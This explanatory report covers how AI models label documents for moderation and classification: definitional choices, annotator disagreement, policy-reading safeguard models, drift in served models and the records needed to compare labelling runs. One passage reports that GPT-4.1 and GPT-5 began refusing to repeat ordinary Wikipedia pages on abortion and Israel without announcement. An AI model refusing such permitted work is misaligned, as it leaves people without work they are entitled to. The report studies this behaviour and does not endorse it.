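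Most definitions of hate speech center on an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Labels from different definitions, and from people, differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. HarmBench probably also contained few cases to disagree about, because it has no hate speech category, but the WildChat results support the same conclusion. On intent, the larger models disagreed with Opus on fewer than three conversations per 1,000 when given only the paragraph, which left little room for improvement.

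### Agreement without validity

The main objection to the loop is that it rewards agreement, and a bad definition can produce agreement too. A rule that any grant description naming an ethnic group is "related to DEI" would be easy to apply consistently, but it would wrongly flag the grant for the Dutch colonial house in Albany.

He, Nadeem and colleagues' formula makes this easy to see. They measure disagreement about a case as

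D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of readings that reach judgment y. With 12 readings and two possible judgments, D is 0 if all 12 agree and 1 if they split six to six. The best text is then the one with the lowest value of

(largest D in any case) + λ × (penalty)

The penalty can cover length, poor readability or distance from the original wording, and λ sets its weight. A rule under which every case complies would have a D of 0 everywhere, so only a penalty for distance from the original wording would count against it.

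Berlin and Swanda answer that models using a constitution matched human expert judgment more closely than models using any shorter definition. This was clearest for non-violent crime, where the human labels were closer to the constitution's labels than to those of any other definition. However, the annotators had the constitution in front of them, so their agreement with the models shows that both interpreted the text in similar ways. They could agree just as closely when using a text that defined crime badly. Berlin and Swanda also treat the annotators' departures from the text, such as those on piracy, as mistakes, but the constitution may instead cover more than the annotators think "crime" should.

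The history of the harassment constitution is better evidence. The first version excluded political criticism of public figures, and a model using it missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people had labelled as harassment. All four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26 it missed, and 17 of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. By version 1.5, the F1 score had risen from 0.47 to 0.65, but the model still missed 48% of the conversations labelled as harassment, even though the constitution had sharply reduced disagreement on harassment. The changes to the constitution came from disagreements between models on other conversations, so the loop moved the labels towards human judgment without copying the human labels.

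A stronger test would use people who know the category well but haven't read the constitution, such as staff who investigate harassment complaints. Where their labels differed from those assigned under the constitution, the operator would have to justify the rule or change it.

Berlin and Swanda's rulings are also one company's choices. Their constitution doesn't count hostility towards a chatbot as harassment, and it generally requires more than a single insult. A school might reasonably want a rule that covers one cruel message. People can at least object to such choices when the rule is written down (the next section discusses who should have the authority to make them). But Berlin and Swanda haven't published the constitutions, because the documents contain harmful examples, so outsiders can't check most of the rulings.

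### Models trained to read a policy

A conventional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, not from the policy behind them, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. Several developers now train models to read a policy supplied with each document. The best known are the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a policy and a text and return a label with written reasoning. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding labels that matched those of human experts.

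OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested whether models could label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, and the model that OpenAI had trained further to make the larger safeguard model scored 32.5%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the safeguard models' written reasoning may misstate the policy.

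Researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne tested the same models on harder policies in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). They paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29, and the third had about 33 rules in an invented vocabulary. The table shows how often a model identified exactly which rules a conversation broke.

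| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one error makes the whole answer count as wrong. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would have judged about 96% of individual rules correctly under both of the first two policies, so its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% may reflect only the larger number of rules. The safeguard model's accuracy per rule would have fallen from about 94% to 87%, which suggests that the exceptions did make it less accurate. Other models determined the correct answers by majority vote, and people checked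 only a sample.

The safeguard model recovered most of this loss when it judged one rule at a time and the researchers supplied the relevant exceptions. This may explain why its smaller version did fairly well in Berlin and Swanda's tests, where each prompt covered only one category. An operator with a long codebook should probably split it the same way.

Even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea, which is a familiar error in over-flagging. Models also often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most with the two complex policies, so newer models may handle them better.

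Training a model to read policies doesn't guarantee that it uses them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and kept the others. A model that relied on the policy should then have labelled the conversations safe. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained for custom policies, did so in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and a version of Qwen that reasoned first did so in 82%. Li and colleagues were promoting their own competing model, but the test is simple enough for any operator to repeat. Some products keep their built-in categories even when given a policy. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard-Gen accepts a policy as background but still uses its own fixed list of harms.

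Chakrabarti and colleagues, some of whom work for the moderation company Zentropi, trained their model, CoPE, on the same texts with opposite labels under strict and permissive policies, so that it couldn't succeed by learning the usual meaning of "hate speech". It did well on most categories and worst on harassment, where its F1 score was 0.73. The method needs policies that independent readers apply with at least 0.9 agreement, which the researchers admit may rule out very subjective categories. They add that it is "immaterial" to the training whether a policy's answers are wise. That is sensible for training a model to follow instructions, but it leaves the policy's validity entirely to whoever writes it.

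### When a longer text isn't worth writing

In a review the size of the NEH's, a detailed definition mainly takes up people's time, since sending even a very long one to a model with 1,162 descriptions is cheap. On a large platform, computing costs matter too. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches. To save money, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that a slower reasoning model reads.

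Before writing a long codebook, an operator can have two or three models label a sample using a short definition. If the models rarely disagree, as with hate speech, and a person finds few errors in the labels they share, a longer definition would fix little. If they disagree often, the operator can group the disagreements by the question that caused them. A rule on piracy is well worth writing because it would settle about a hundred HarmBench conversations. One WildChat disagreement concerned a gamer's pun that combined a monster's name with a slur. Labeling that conversation by hand would be quicker than writing a rule that every model must then read with every document.

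More rules also give a model more chances to make a mistake, and the rules can conflict. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, the three strongest models still had 191 disagreements on WildChat. More than 20 arose because a rule about slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. Adding a sentence could settle which rule has priority, but each addition has to be consistent with everything already in the text.

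He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that legislators sometimes leave language open on purpose, so that a law can cover situations nobody foresaw. This works because courts and agencies can correct bad readings later. An open definition is reasonable in a sweep if a person checks every flagged document before anyone acts on it and missed documents do little harm. It would have been a poor choice for the NEH review, where nobody corrected the wrong flags.

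### Documents that no text will settle

Some documents don't contain the fact that the label depends on. One WildChat user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on the user's own machines "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus treated this as education, while the other five models flagged it as helping with crime. Under the constitution, a plausible lawful purpose is acceptable, but its wording can't settle whether this user has one. Berlin and Swanda found that the text was ambiguous in most of the remaining disagreements they checked, and that a person could settle them only by first deciding how suspicious to be.

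Each constitution included a level of caution that was meant to fix that view in advance. For harassment the level was "HIGH", which meant flagging only when every required element was unambiguously present. But models given the same instruction still differed on what they treated as unambiguous. A stricter default, such as "assume a lawful purpose unless the user states otherwise", would produce more consistent labels. Models would also label some criminals as students under that default, and no wording could prevent this without more information about the user.

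Other documents are hard to label because the definition depends on a matter of degree. "Sustained" hostility could mean three messages or ten, and a rule that sets the number at three makes the label easy to apply. But the rule also applies the label to someone who sent three mild messages and not to someone who sent two vicious ones. If the number of messages is only a rough sign of what the operator cares about, a person should read the cases near the cutoff, even when every model agrees on them.

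## Categories on which people disagree

Careful readers may agree about everything in a document and still disagree about what a category such as "hate speech" or "DEI" should cover. A written ruling can specify whether a model should count piracy as crime, but people who disagree with the ruling may still reject it.

### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why some of these disputes never end. He imagined a sport, a little like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. Everyone accepts that speed and direction both matter, but one team's supporters care most about speed and another's about direction, and no result could prove either side wrong.

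Gallie thinks people use the words "art", "democracy" and "social justice" to praise something with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. For example, one person may think democracy is mainly the power to vote a government out, while another thinks it is mainly citizens' constant participation in politics. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use. New circumstances can also change what deserves the praise.

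People can also argue endlessly because they use one word for two unrelated things. To exclude these cases, Gallie requires that all sides recognize the authority of the same original example or tradition, and that their competition plausibly helps to develop it.

"Harassment" and "DEI" fit Gallie's account only partly. People use "harassment" to condemn, not to praise, and the two sides in the NEH case shared no example of DEI that they both admired. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls "artificial general intelligence" contested because a single system can qualify under one definition and fail under another, but it leaves open whether the term fits Gallie's account. An operator doesn't have to settle whether a category meets all of Gallie's conditions, because separate labels for the rival meanings help whether or not it does.

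Readers who disagree because a document is borderline may change their answers a week later, while readers with rival definitions disagree about the same kind of document every time. An operator can tell the two apart by giving all the readers one written definition and having them label the documents again. Disagreement that disappears probably came from rival definitions. The rest comes from borderline documents, missing information or carelessness.

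### One document under two definitions

Gallie finds two popular readings of "social justice". The merit reading is that society should reward people according to what they deserve. The sharing reading is that everyone who contributes should get what they need for a worthwhile life.

Suppose a foundation wants to find grant applications that "promote social justice". One application reads, "We will pay the university fees of the twenty pupils with the highest marks in an anonymous exam, open to every school in the county."

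The answer is "Yes" under the merit definition, because the exam rewards performance and family connections can't influence the marking. It is "No" under the sharing definition, because the money goes to the top twenty whether or not they need it. The two readers disagree even though both have read the application correctly and have no reason to hesitate.

Now suppose the foundation labels 1,000 applications under both definitions, with these invented results:

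| | Yes under sharing | No under sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes under merit | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| No under merit | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

A sweep with a single yes-or-no label would flag 35% of the applications under either definition. The matching rates would hide the fact that 400 applications change labels with the definition and only 150 qualify under both. The scholarship's organisers, told only "No", also couldn't tell whether to complain about the reading or the definition.

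### One definition with stated authority

An operator who has to act on the labels usually needs a single definition, because a foundation, for example, can't both fund and reject an application. Publishing the definition lets people know the standard in advance and gives them something specific to appeal against. The definition should come from somebody entitled to set it, such as a legislature, an employer or the members of an online community. In the NEH review, the executive order was the obvious source, but Fox replaced its wording with a broader question.

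Someone with the authority to choose a definition can still choose a bad one. A company could define harassment to exclude anything its managers do, then label every complaint correctly under that definition. This would mislead people who read the results, because they would take "harassment" in its usual sense. There is also no neutral definition to use instead. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal, institutional and academic definitions of hate speech differ substantially in what they cover and where they set the threshold.

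The best reply is to use a label that makes a narrower claim. Gallie distinguishes between discovering what a term really means and proposing a meaning that the disputants agree to follow. An operator needs only an agreed meaning, and can label a document "breaches section 4 of the staff policy" instead of "harassment". A bad policy would still be unfair, but critics would know to direct their objections at the policy.

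### The distribution of human judgements

Many researchers who study "human label variation" think disagreement between annotators is worth keeping. If nine people label a comment, a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote can give the same majority label, but the four dissenters may be the people the comment insults. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises a growing literature that makes this argument. On this view, the target is p, the share of people who would apply the label.

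A model can predict the amount of disagreement correctly and still be wrong about what most people think. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who apply a label. If 20% of people call a comment hateful and a model predicts 80%, the result is 0.16 in both cases. The paper therefore also compares the predicted share with the real one.

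The share p is hard to interpret because it depends on whom the operator asks and mixes people's values with their mistakes. A share of 40% might come from two groups with rival definitions, from a comment that makes no sense out of context, or from tired labellers. Estimating p precisely also requires many people. A 5–4 vote among nine randomly chosen people is compatible with a true share from about 27% to 81%.

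An operator can reduce these problems by naming the population, asking more people and having some of them label the same documents twice. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) goes further and models individual annotators from their past labels and explanations, which can work only if each annotator is fairly consistent. But p still doesn't determine what to do with a comment. Somebody has to choose a threshold, such as removing comments that at least 70% of people would call hateful.

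### Separate labels for rival definitions

The operator can also run the sweep once under each definition and publish all the results. Mamaev and colleagues recommend reading any set of labels together with the definition used to produce it, and reporting how much the labels change under a rival definition and under a paraphrase. Reporting results under several definitions suits research particularly well, because readers can see whether a conclusion still holds when the definition changes.

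However, somebody has to choose which definitions to include, and a long list lets everyone quote the result they prefer. Separate labels also don't decide who gets a grant. The operator can answer both complaints by naming the definition that will govern decisions before running the sweep. The other labels then show which decisions depend on that choice. In the invented example, 600 of the 1,000 applications get the same label under either definition.

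The extra sweeps may not be necessary. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks published definitions into elements, such as whether hate speech can be implicit, and recombines them into new prompts. If the definitions are combinations of such elements, an operator could label each document once for each element and work out its label under every definition from those answers.

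It is hard to make decisions about individuals without a single definition that has proper authority. Separate labels are better for most research. When the question is about people's opinions, such as how many users would find a post offensive, the right target is the distribution of labels.

### Disputed cases on Reddit

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions on the same content. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of 4.3 million actions.

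Many of these disputes were people correcting a bot's mistakes rather than disagreeing about values. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last, and the person had usually restored something that the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for transgender topics. The exact share of such corrections is uncertain, because the paper also reports that 54% of disputed actions came from cases with no bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%.

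Trolling and brigading (users of one community descending on another to disrupt it) were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones. Both depend on intent, which a single comment often doesn't reveal, so missing information may explain many of these disputes better than rival definitions do.

The researchers also gave six models 24,000 of the comments, with each community's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove them. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 where human moderators had disagreed, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

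That result overstates how poorly the models did, because the study treated the last moderation action as the correct one. It marked a model wrong for agreeing with the overruled moderator, even if both readings were defensible. The models also judged comments without the surrounding conversation. Alipour and colleagues suspect that better models won't solve the problem, but these scores can't show that.

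### Prompted disagreement as a warning sign

Asking several people about every document is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which documents they will disagree on. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had GPT-5.4 Nano judge 1,000 comments in five roles, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. In each role, the model decided whether to keep or remove the comment and gave reasons. The researchers expected people to disagree most when the model's reasons were similar across roles but its decisions differed, since this might reflect a conflict of values.

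| Reasons and decisions of the five roles | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, same decision | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar reasons, same decision | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different reasons, different decisions | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar reasons, different decisions | 127 | 0.81 |

Here "same decision" means that at least four of the five roles agreed. The combined signal correlated with human disagreement at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the split in votes alone. When all five copies got the same prompt, the advantage over a simpler measure disappeared, so it came from the different roles and not from repeated sampling.

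A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in human disagreement. The roles also split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending every split to a person would save little work. The paper treats comments where the roles made the same decision for similar reasons as the safest to automate, but people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones where the roles agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so this may be chance.

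One comment complained that unnamed people were "destroying everything we built". The harm and community-norms roles recommended removing it, while the free-expression and legal roles recommended keeping it, and human labellers were also deeply divided. They may have weighed free speech differently or imagined different targets. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

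### Ideological personas

Giving a model a political identity can change its labels with little change in its overall accuracy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six older open models take a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. The models then labelled hateful content as the personas with the most extreme results. On one general collection, Qwen2.5-32B was 80.8% accurate without a persona and 81.3% accurate on average with one.

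The differences were much larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human labellers had marked as hateful. These are the shares that Llama 3.1 70B flagged:

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

The personas were more likely to flag attacks on their own side. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts whatever the target.

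Milder personas would probably have had less effect. The study can't show how real conservatives or socialists would label these posts, because the model may be exaggerating what it has read about them. Personas are therefore a poor substitute for asking people, though they could help an operator find politically sensitive documents.

### The reclaimed-slur audit

Members of a group sometimes use slurs for their own group among themselves, with pride or affection. In a November 2026 audit, *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested whether AI systems could distinguish these "reclaimed" uses from derogatory ones in 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. The systems were four general models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older tool that scores text for toxicity.

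Agreement with the reference labels was poor, with kappas from about −0.10 to 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for 59% of the posts, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, both with definitions added to the prompt. The systems also differed greatly from one another, so whether a platform removes a post may depend on which company's system it uses. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so part of the difference between systems comes from the test.

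The reference labels came from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 21 labellers from the communities concerned through the networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. It makes sense to ask these people because they know how their communities use the words and suffer when a platform removes harmless posts. But they all came from AI research circles, and the researchers don't claim that the labellers represent anyone else.

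The annotators also disagreed with each other about whether a use was reclaimed at all. Alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the slur against gay people and −0.03 for the slur against Black people. The earlier study's stated main finding is that members of a community don't share one view of these words. The audit nevertheless used the majority label as its standard.

When labellers agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is a very weak standard that even an excellent reader would often fail to match. The audit found the lowest agreement on the slur against Black people and concluded that the systems handle Black users' language worst. This may well be true, but such weak reference labels would produce low agreement for that slur even if it were not. WildGuard's result is more convincing because a system that flags nearly everything will flag the reclaimed posts,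 no matter which posts those are.

The labellers and the models didn't always answer the same question. The labellers had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. The prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement with that prompt may have come from this instruction. The audit also counted every non-reclaimed use as derogatory, although some posts used one of the words as British slang for cigarettes.

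Explicit definitions helped some systems but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved most when the researchers added that reclaimed language doesn't violate its policy, and its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. On average, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more lenient towards real abuse.

A single label also hides how much people's judgement of a post depends on who wrote it. For the slur against Black people, Perspective API's scores differed by 0.42 on average from the share of labellers who would report a post if its author was Black, but by only 0.14 from the share who would report it if the author was not. Giving each post two labels, one assuming the author is Black and one assuming the author is not, would record how the judgement changes.

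### Sending disputed documents to people

Chance and Chang recommend human review for categories that depend on who is speaking, and Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. Reviewers help most when they have something the model lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or the authority to make a ruling, because a reviewer who sees only the same short text may also have to guess.

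Documents that lack information should go to someone who can look it up. If the definition is agreed but the document is borderline, two or three people can read it, and the operator can record their votes. If people disagree about the definition itself, sending the document to a reviewer makes the result depend on who is on duty. The scholarship application should therefore go to whoever sets the foundation's policy, and their answer should apply to every application that raises the same question.

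## When the definition, the model or the documents change

Suppose a foundation flags 10% of its grant applications as "promoting social justice" one year and 25% the next. In between, it revised its definition, its provider replaced the model, and new applications arrived. Any of these changes could explain the rise, and the two percentages alone can't show which one does.

New documents can raise the share flagged even when the model's error rates stay the same. In the earlier example of a rare category, a rise in prevalence from 2% to 10% raised the share flagged from 11.7% to 18.5%. Applicants may also reword the same projects, for example by dropping "inclusive" once they learn that the word makes a flag more likely. The model's accuracy can also change with the documents. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) warns that models often do better on texts from their training data, so a model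 might label older tweets more accurately than recent ones.

A revised definition can have larger effects than its announcement suggests. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes how an update to a test of AI agents changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable. When the researchers regraded 800 saved runs under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

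### Criteria drift

Definitions can also change unannounced, because people often revise their criteria as they look at more examples. Their early and late labels then follow different rules. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine developers spend up to 40 minutes grading GPT-3.5's output and building automatic checks to match their grades. GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets.

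Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs were mixed, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

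Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not have settled the criteria, because the developers kept adapting them to the model's outputs. The study is too small and short to show this, and it doesn't report how many grades the new criteria would have changed. But anyone who defines "harassment" has the same difficulty, because they need criteria to label documents and discover some of those criteria only by labelling.

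Criteria drift is especially misleading when people label documents in date order, because if a labeller gradually becomes more lenient, the documents will seem to change over time. Shuffling the documents before labelling prevents this. The labeller should also redo the early labels once the definition has settled, just as the repair loop relabels the whole set after each new rule.

Later evidence shows that people's judgements are unstable, but not always that their criteria have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a human, was the same both times. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, a change that could be due to chance, and the researchers gave roughly the same weight to originality, clarity and other qualities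 in both rounds. Individual scores were only moderately repeatable (0.59 on a correlation-like measure where 1 is perfect). The evidence for a shared change in standards is therefore weaker than "drifts" in the title suggests.

Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings, and its newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the idea that was repeated unchanged had gained 0.44 points, so the higher scores were not evidence that the ideas had improved.

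Comparing labellers with each other would not have revealed this. As *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) points out, if all the reviewers of an AI agent change their standards together, the agent seems to have changed. An operator can detect a shared drift by mixing some old documents into each new batch.

### How much served models change

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes two ways a company can change a model it serves over the internet. In "version drift", the company changes how the same model runs, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the model's name now leads to a different model, or to none.

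Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. Each model answered 5,400 times in September 2026 and 5,400 times five weeks later, with the same prompts. The table shows how much more money founders from elite universities received, in standard deviations, and how many founders received any.

| Model | Elite advantage, September | October | Founders funded, September | October |
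|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.57 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, then 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Mistral showed no change that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Claude's change did, even in a strict test that treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of replies, as independent observations. GPT-5.6 Sol's change was not significant in the strict test, and its elite advantage had changed almost as much within the September run. The Gemini row compares two different models because Google began redirecting requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash on 8 October, and Facchini then requested 3.8 Flash by name.

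The share of founders funded, the closest measure here to a flag rate, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the models funded everyone and were so far from answering "No" that yes-or-no records were unlikely to show a change.

Facchini found that GPT-4.1's elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over a year, with identical prompts and the same dated model name. The nine effects measured, which also covered gender and origin, changed as a group (p = 0.005), but no single effect's change passed the strict test. The outputs alone can't show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

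*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covers a shorter period but many more subjects. Dai, Lurie and colleagues saved fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and asked models every two weeks to repeat them. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals rose from 20% to 60% of the pages on Israel's global image. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from none to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change.

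These jumps involve few pages, since each topic had about ten. The abortion figure comes from two pages. To check for ordinary variation between runs, Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. The reruns show that the refusals were not due to chance, but they can't show how much had changed, because there were no 100-run tests from before the jump.

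Refusing to repeat a page is also different from labelling it, and most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the page's length. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate tool that labels text with categories such as violence and hate, does something closer to labelling a collection of documents. The share of texts it flagged stayed constant between public updates.

*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), the most direct test on labelling, also found stability. It ran 14 labelling tasks twice with GPT-4, about six months apart in 2023, and accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points. GPT-4 is long outdated, and accuracy can stay steady even when individual labels change. Still, a change in the flag rate alone is not enough to conclude that a served model has changed. A sharp change on one subject is also easy to miss, because two pages out of 3,121 don't visibly change the overall rate.

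### A crossed test

To separate the causes, the foundation can label one fixed set of documents with each combination of model and definition. Here it uses last year's applications:

| | Old definition | New definition | Effect of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| New model | 17% | 22% | +5 points |
| Effect of the model | +7 points | +8 points | |

The new definition adds 4 points with the old model, and the new model adds 7 points with the old definition. Together they would take the flag rate from 10% to 21%. The actual figure is 22%, and the extra point is the interaction:

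interaction = (22 − 17) − (14 − 10) = 1 point

Of the 12-point rise, 4 points therefore come from changing the definition, 7 from changing the model, and 1 from the interaction between the two changes. A report should list the interaction separately because neither change produces it alone.

The interaction amounts to ten documents in a set of 1,000, which could be ordinary variation between runs, so the foundation should repeat each of the four sweeps. Its direction also depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or relative to the original number of flags. The new definition adds more percentage points with the new model, but it increases the number of flags by 40% with the old model and 29% with the new one.

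The remaining 3 points come from the change in documents. The same model and definition flag 25% of this year's applications and 22% of last year's. If each year had about 1,000 applications, a difference of that size could well be chance.

Mamaev and colleagues provide real figures for such a test, from their comparison of the Crowd Counting Consortium's two definitions of protest:

| Model | Flagged, 2021 edition | Flagged, 2024 edition | Labels that changed |
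|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 68.6% | 61.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 66.1% | 57.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 70.3% | 20.3% |

An operator who moved from Gemma and the 2021 edition to Sonnet and the 2024 edition would have seen the flag rate rise from 68.6% to 70.3%, although the new definition is stricter. The new definition alone lowered Gemma's rate by 7.3 points. Switching to Sonnet under the old edition added 3.4 points. The interaction between the two changes added another 5.6 points, because the new edition lowered Sonnet's rate much less than Gemma's.

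Sonnet also had the smallest change in flag rate but the most changed labels, so a crossed test should compare the totals and count the documents whose labels changed.

### Records that make a comparison possible

The foundation can run this test only if it kept the right records:

| Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Every version of the definition, with dates | Nobody can tell whether an old label was a mistake or followed an older rule |
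| The model name requested and the name returned with each reply | A redirect to another model can look like a change in the documents |
| The full prompt, the settings and the rule for turning replies into labels | A rerun may ask a different question |
| The raw replies, with dates | Nobody can check how the program produced the labels |
| A fixed test set, with the exact texts | The effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of new documents |

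The NEH case left no definition and no model version, so nobody could reconstruct the old half of a crossed test.

Raw replies are valuable even when nobody can repeat the study. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in prompts. About ten weeks after the measurements, the provider no longer served four of them, so Sarkar could not rerun the study. But 293 saved outputs made it possible to recheck the analysis.

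Sarkar examined seven claims and assumptions, and the only one that held firmly was that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model. Most of the others failed because of small samples or unrecorded choices in the analysis, not because the models had changed. For example, two reasonable rules for combining repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models. Sarkar also withdrew a claim that two companies' models were inaccessible, because a time limit in Sarkar's own software may have caused the access failures.

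Recording the model's name isn't enough to show whether the model has changed. In Facchini's 2026 runs, the name returned always matched the name requested, including for Claude, whose results changed. Rerunning the fixed test set helps detect such changes. Suppose two runs on the same day give different labels to 6 of 300 documents. If a run a month later differs from the first on 30, the model has probably changed. The operator should keep the test documents out of the prompt's examples and occasionally add newer documents to the test set as a separate group.

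Human reference labels also need updating after a definition is revised. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes relabelling only the records that the revision affects, automatically where the new rule is exact and by hand where it is ambiguous. This saves a lot of expensive human work. Partial relabelling is riskier for a model's labels, because editing one part of a prompt can change labels that the edit shouldn't affect. Rerunning the model on every document is usually cheap enough to do instead.

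### When the old model has been withdrawn

The best time to run a crossed test is before the old model shuts down. Providers often give some warning, but it can be shorter than promised. OpenAI's documented notice period for generally available models is six months, yet in October 2026 the company announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down in January 2027. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Operators who expect to repeat a sweep for years can avoid the problem by using an open model and keeping a copy of it.

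If the old model is gone, the foundation can't measure the 14% in the table. It still has the saved labels behind the 10%, and it can run the new model under both definitions to get the 17% and 22%. Changing the model then accounts for 7 points under the old definition, and changing the definition accounts for 5 points with the new model. Those 5 points include the interaction, which the foundation can't separate out without the 14%.

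Adjusting the old flag rates by a fixed amount is unsafe because a new model can change some groups' rates more than others. It might work for some comparisons. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a Claude model ranked AI agents in the same order as a GPT model but scored them about 11.5 points higher. But in Facchini's study, DeepSeek V3.1 funded 58.9% of founders and its successor funded 73.9%, while the gap between elite and other founders grew from about 7 points to 33. Adding 15 points to each group's old rate would have left the gap at about 7 points.

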